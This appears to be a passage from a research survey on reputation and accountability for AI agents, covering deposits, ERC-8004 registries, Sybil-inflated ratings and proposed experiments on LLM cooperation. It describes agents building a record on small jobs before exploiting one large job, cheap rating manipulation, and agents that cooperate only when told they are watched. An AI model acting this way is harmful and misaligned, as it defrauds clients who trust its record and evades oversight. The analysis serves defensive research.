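A deposit that an agent loses for misconduct makes a new identity costly. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either stay honest or cheat once and start again. In simplified form, honesty pays if:

profit lost while rebuilding + cost of a new identity + deposit ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose an established agent makes $100 a week, a newcomer makes $40 a week until it builds a record, and a new identity costs $1.

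| Time to rebuild the record | Deposit | Largest gain that would not tempt the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | None | $601 |
| One week | None | $61 |
| One week | $1,000 | $1,061 |

The time it takes to rebuild a record matters much more here than the price of a new name. Software may be able to rebuild one quickly. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent could complete many small jobs within hours and then exploit its record on one large job.

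A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because it attracts larger jobs. A fixed deposit that protects clients while an agent's jobs are small may therefore be too low once the jobs grow. Gatta and colleagues point out that larger deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts in. Someone must still establish that the agent cheated before taking its deposit.

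Hu and colleagues object that deposits replace reputation with economic regulation. That is partly true, but the two can work together because, under the formula, an agent needs a smaller deposit the more future business it would lose by cheating.

#### Verified identities and signed credentials

Identity checks on operators limit both whitewashing and Sybil attacks, but they exclude anonymous operators and require trust in whoever does the checking. Signed credentials, such as a certificate that an agent passed a translation test, are easier to carry between platforms, but the agent chooses which ones to show. If 10 clients have signed favourable statements about B and 40 have signed unfavourable ones, B will present the 10. Prospective clients therefore also need a record that B doesn't control, so that they can see the unfavourable statements.

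The controls that Hu and colleagues prefer are still needed, because a spending cap can prevent a theft that a bad rating would only punish. But a spending cap doesn't show a client whether B's translations are any good, so reputation is useful too.

### What ERC-8004 records

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* sets out three registries, which record far more about an agent's name than about what is behind it.

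| Registry | What it records | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An agent number, its owner, and a link to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses | Which model, prompt, tools and memory the agent uses, and whether it can do what the file claims |
| Reputation | Ratings, optional tags, the rater's address and an optional link to further details | Whether the raters are separate parties |
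| Validation | A request to check some work, the validator's address and a result from 0 to 100 | Whether the validator is competent and honest |

The registration file has no required field for the model or prompt. It has a recommended "version" field for each service address, but in the specification's example this gives the version of the communication protocol. The owner can update the file at any time, and if the file is hosted at an ordinary web address, its contents can change without a new entry on the blockchain. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check that a registered web domain matched the agent's own description of itself.

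An owner can also transfer an agent's identity and its ratings to somebody else, so people can buy a good reputation. *ERC-8217*, a related Ethereum proposal, would let control of an agent pass to whoever acquires a second token without changing the ownership record in ERC-8004, so a client who checked only that record would miss the sale.

Other registries address some of these gaps. Concordium's *CIS-8004* has optional fields for a fingerprint of the agent's metadata and for the date and reason for any revocation. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes an identity that an owner cannot transfer, linked to the agent's registrations on different blockchains. None of these features shows which model is running.

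#### Ratings in practice

One version of Ethereum's ERC-8004 specification has scores from 0 to 100 and requires the agent to authorise each rater in advance. Sybil attacks are still possible under these rules, according to the specification. The software in use is less restrictive. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined it on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators could rate the agent, on almost any numerical scale, without showing that they had ever dealt with it.

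This makes a plain average easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced it to 0. Limiting rating values to 100 would prevent this attack but not inflation, since one extra rating of 100 was enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90. Submitting a rating cost about 0.25 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

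| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The Sybil figures are less certain than the others. The study flagged raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, so it may also have flagged unrelated people who use the same exchange. Repeated templates and scores in the largest groups do suggest automation. There was little to gain from manipulation, because the typical agent on Base with identifiable payments had received only $0.70.

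The ERC-8004 contract stores ratings but doesn't calculate an official score. Each reader chooses whose ratings to average, so two clients can reach different conclusions from the same public record. This flexibility could be a strength if readers had a good way to choose raters. The specification leaves that to separate reviewer-reputation services, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that they did not yet exist. The paper recommends requiring evidence of a real transaction, limiting the influence of each funding source, and making ratings cost more when more money is at stake.

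Anyone can register an agent, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) argues that an entry means only as much as it costs to create. It found that sometimes many wallets registered the same agent, and sometimes one wallet registered many agents. A limit on registrations per wallet would only stop one wallet from registering many agents.

### Sanctions or a description of the game

Better registries can stop an agent from escaping a bad record, but the agent may still ignore it. LLM agents often cooperate more when they are told in a prompt that others will judge them. They may be responding to sanctions, or they may have recognised a story about reputation and be playing the expected role.

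Existing results are mixed. Agents tested by Jung and colleagues cooperated more when told about an audience that did not exist, so the description alone had some effect. In ALIGN, DeepSeek's reasoning model stopped cooperating when the prompt made future payoffs almost worthless. Its choice evidently depended on the consequences described in the prompt. Deterrence normally works this way, as when a driver who has never been fined slows down for a speed camera.

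RepuNet cannot settle the question, because its agents read about reputation and experience its consequences at the same time. Hu and colleagues also note that RepuNet's agents have persistent identities, stable parts and no attackers, and they don't expect these conditions to hold in open networks. As evidence that LLMs don't learn from consequences, they cite a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which LLMs played repeated games. The models' behaviour depended on the prompt, and they failed to develop stable strategies through play.

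The difference matters because the operator writes the prompt. If an agent behaves well only when told that others are watching, an operator can tell it that nobody is. An agent that learns from lost business would be harder to mislead in this way.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying what agents are told independently of what happens to them.

| | Partners refuse known defectors | Partners ignore past conduct |
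|---|---|---|
| **Agents are told that others will judge them** | Both explanations predict cooperation | Agents that follow the description keep cooperating, while agents that respond to sanctions start to defect |
| **Agents are told nothing about judgement** | Agents that respond to sanctions learn to cooperate, while agents that follow the description do not | Both explanations predict little cooperation |

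The top-right and bottom-left cells are the informative ones. The games would have to be long enough for agents to notice how others treat them, and the prompts in the bottom row would have to avoid words such as "trust" and "reputation". Costly choices and several wordings would also help. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* found that costly allocations revealed much more about agents' group-based behaviour, and that in weaker models the size of this behaviour depended on wording.

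Another control would give some agents the same number of refusals at random. If they became just as cooperative, they would be reacting to rejection in general and not to being refused for what they had done. Researchers could then wipe the memories of agents that had learnt to cooperate. If cooperation disappeared, the sanction would have worked only through a memory that the operator can delete.

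For agents already on the market, studying the operators may be more useful. Researchers could follow agents after a run of well-founded bad ratings and record how often their operators repair them, leave them unchanged or bring them back under another name.
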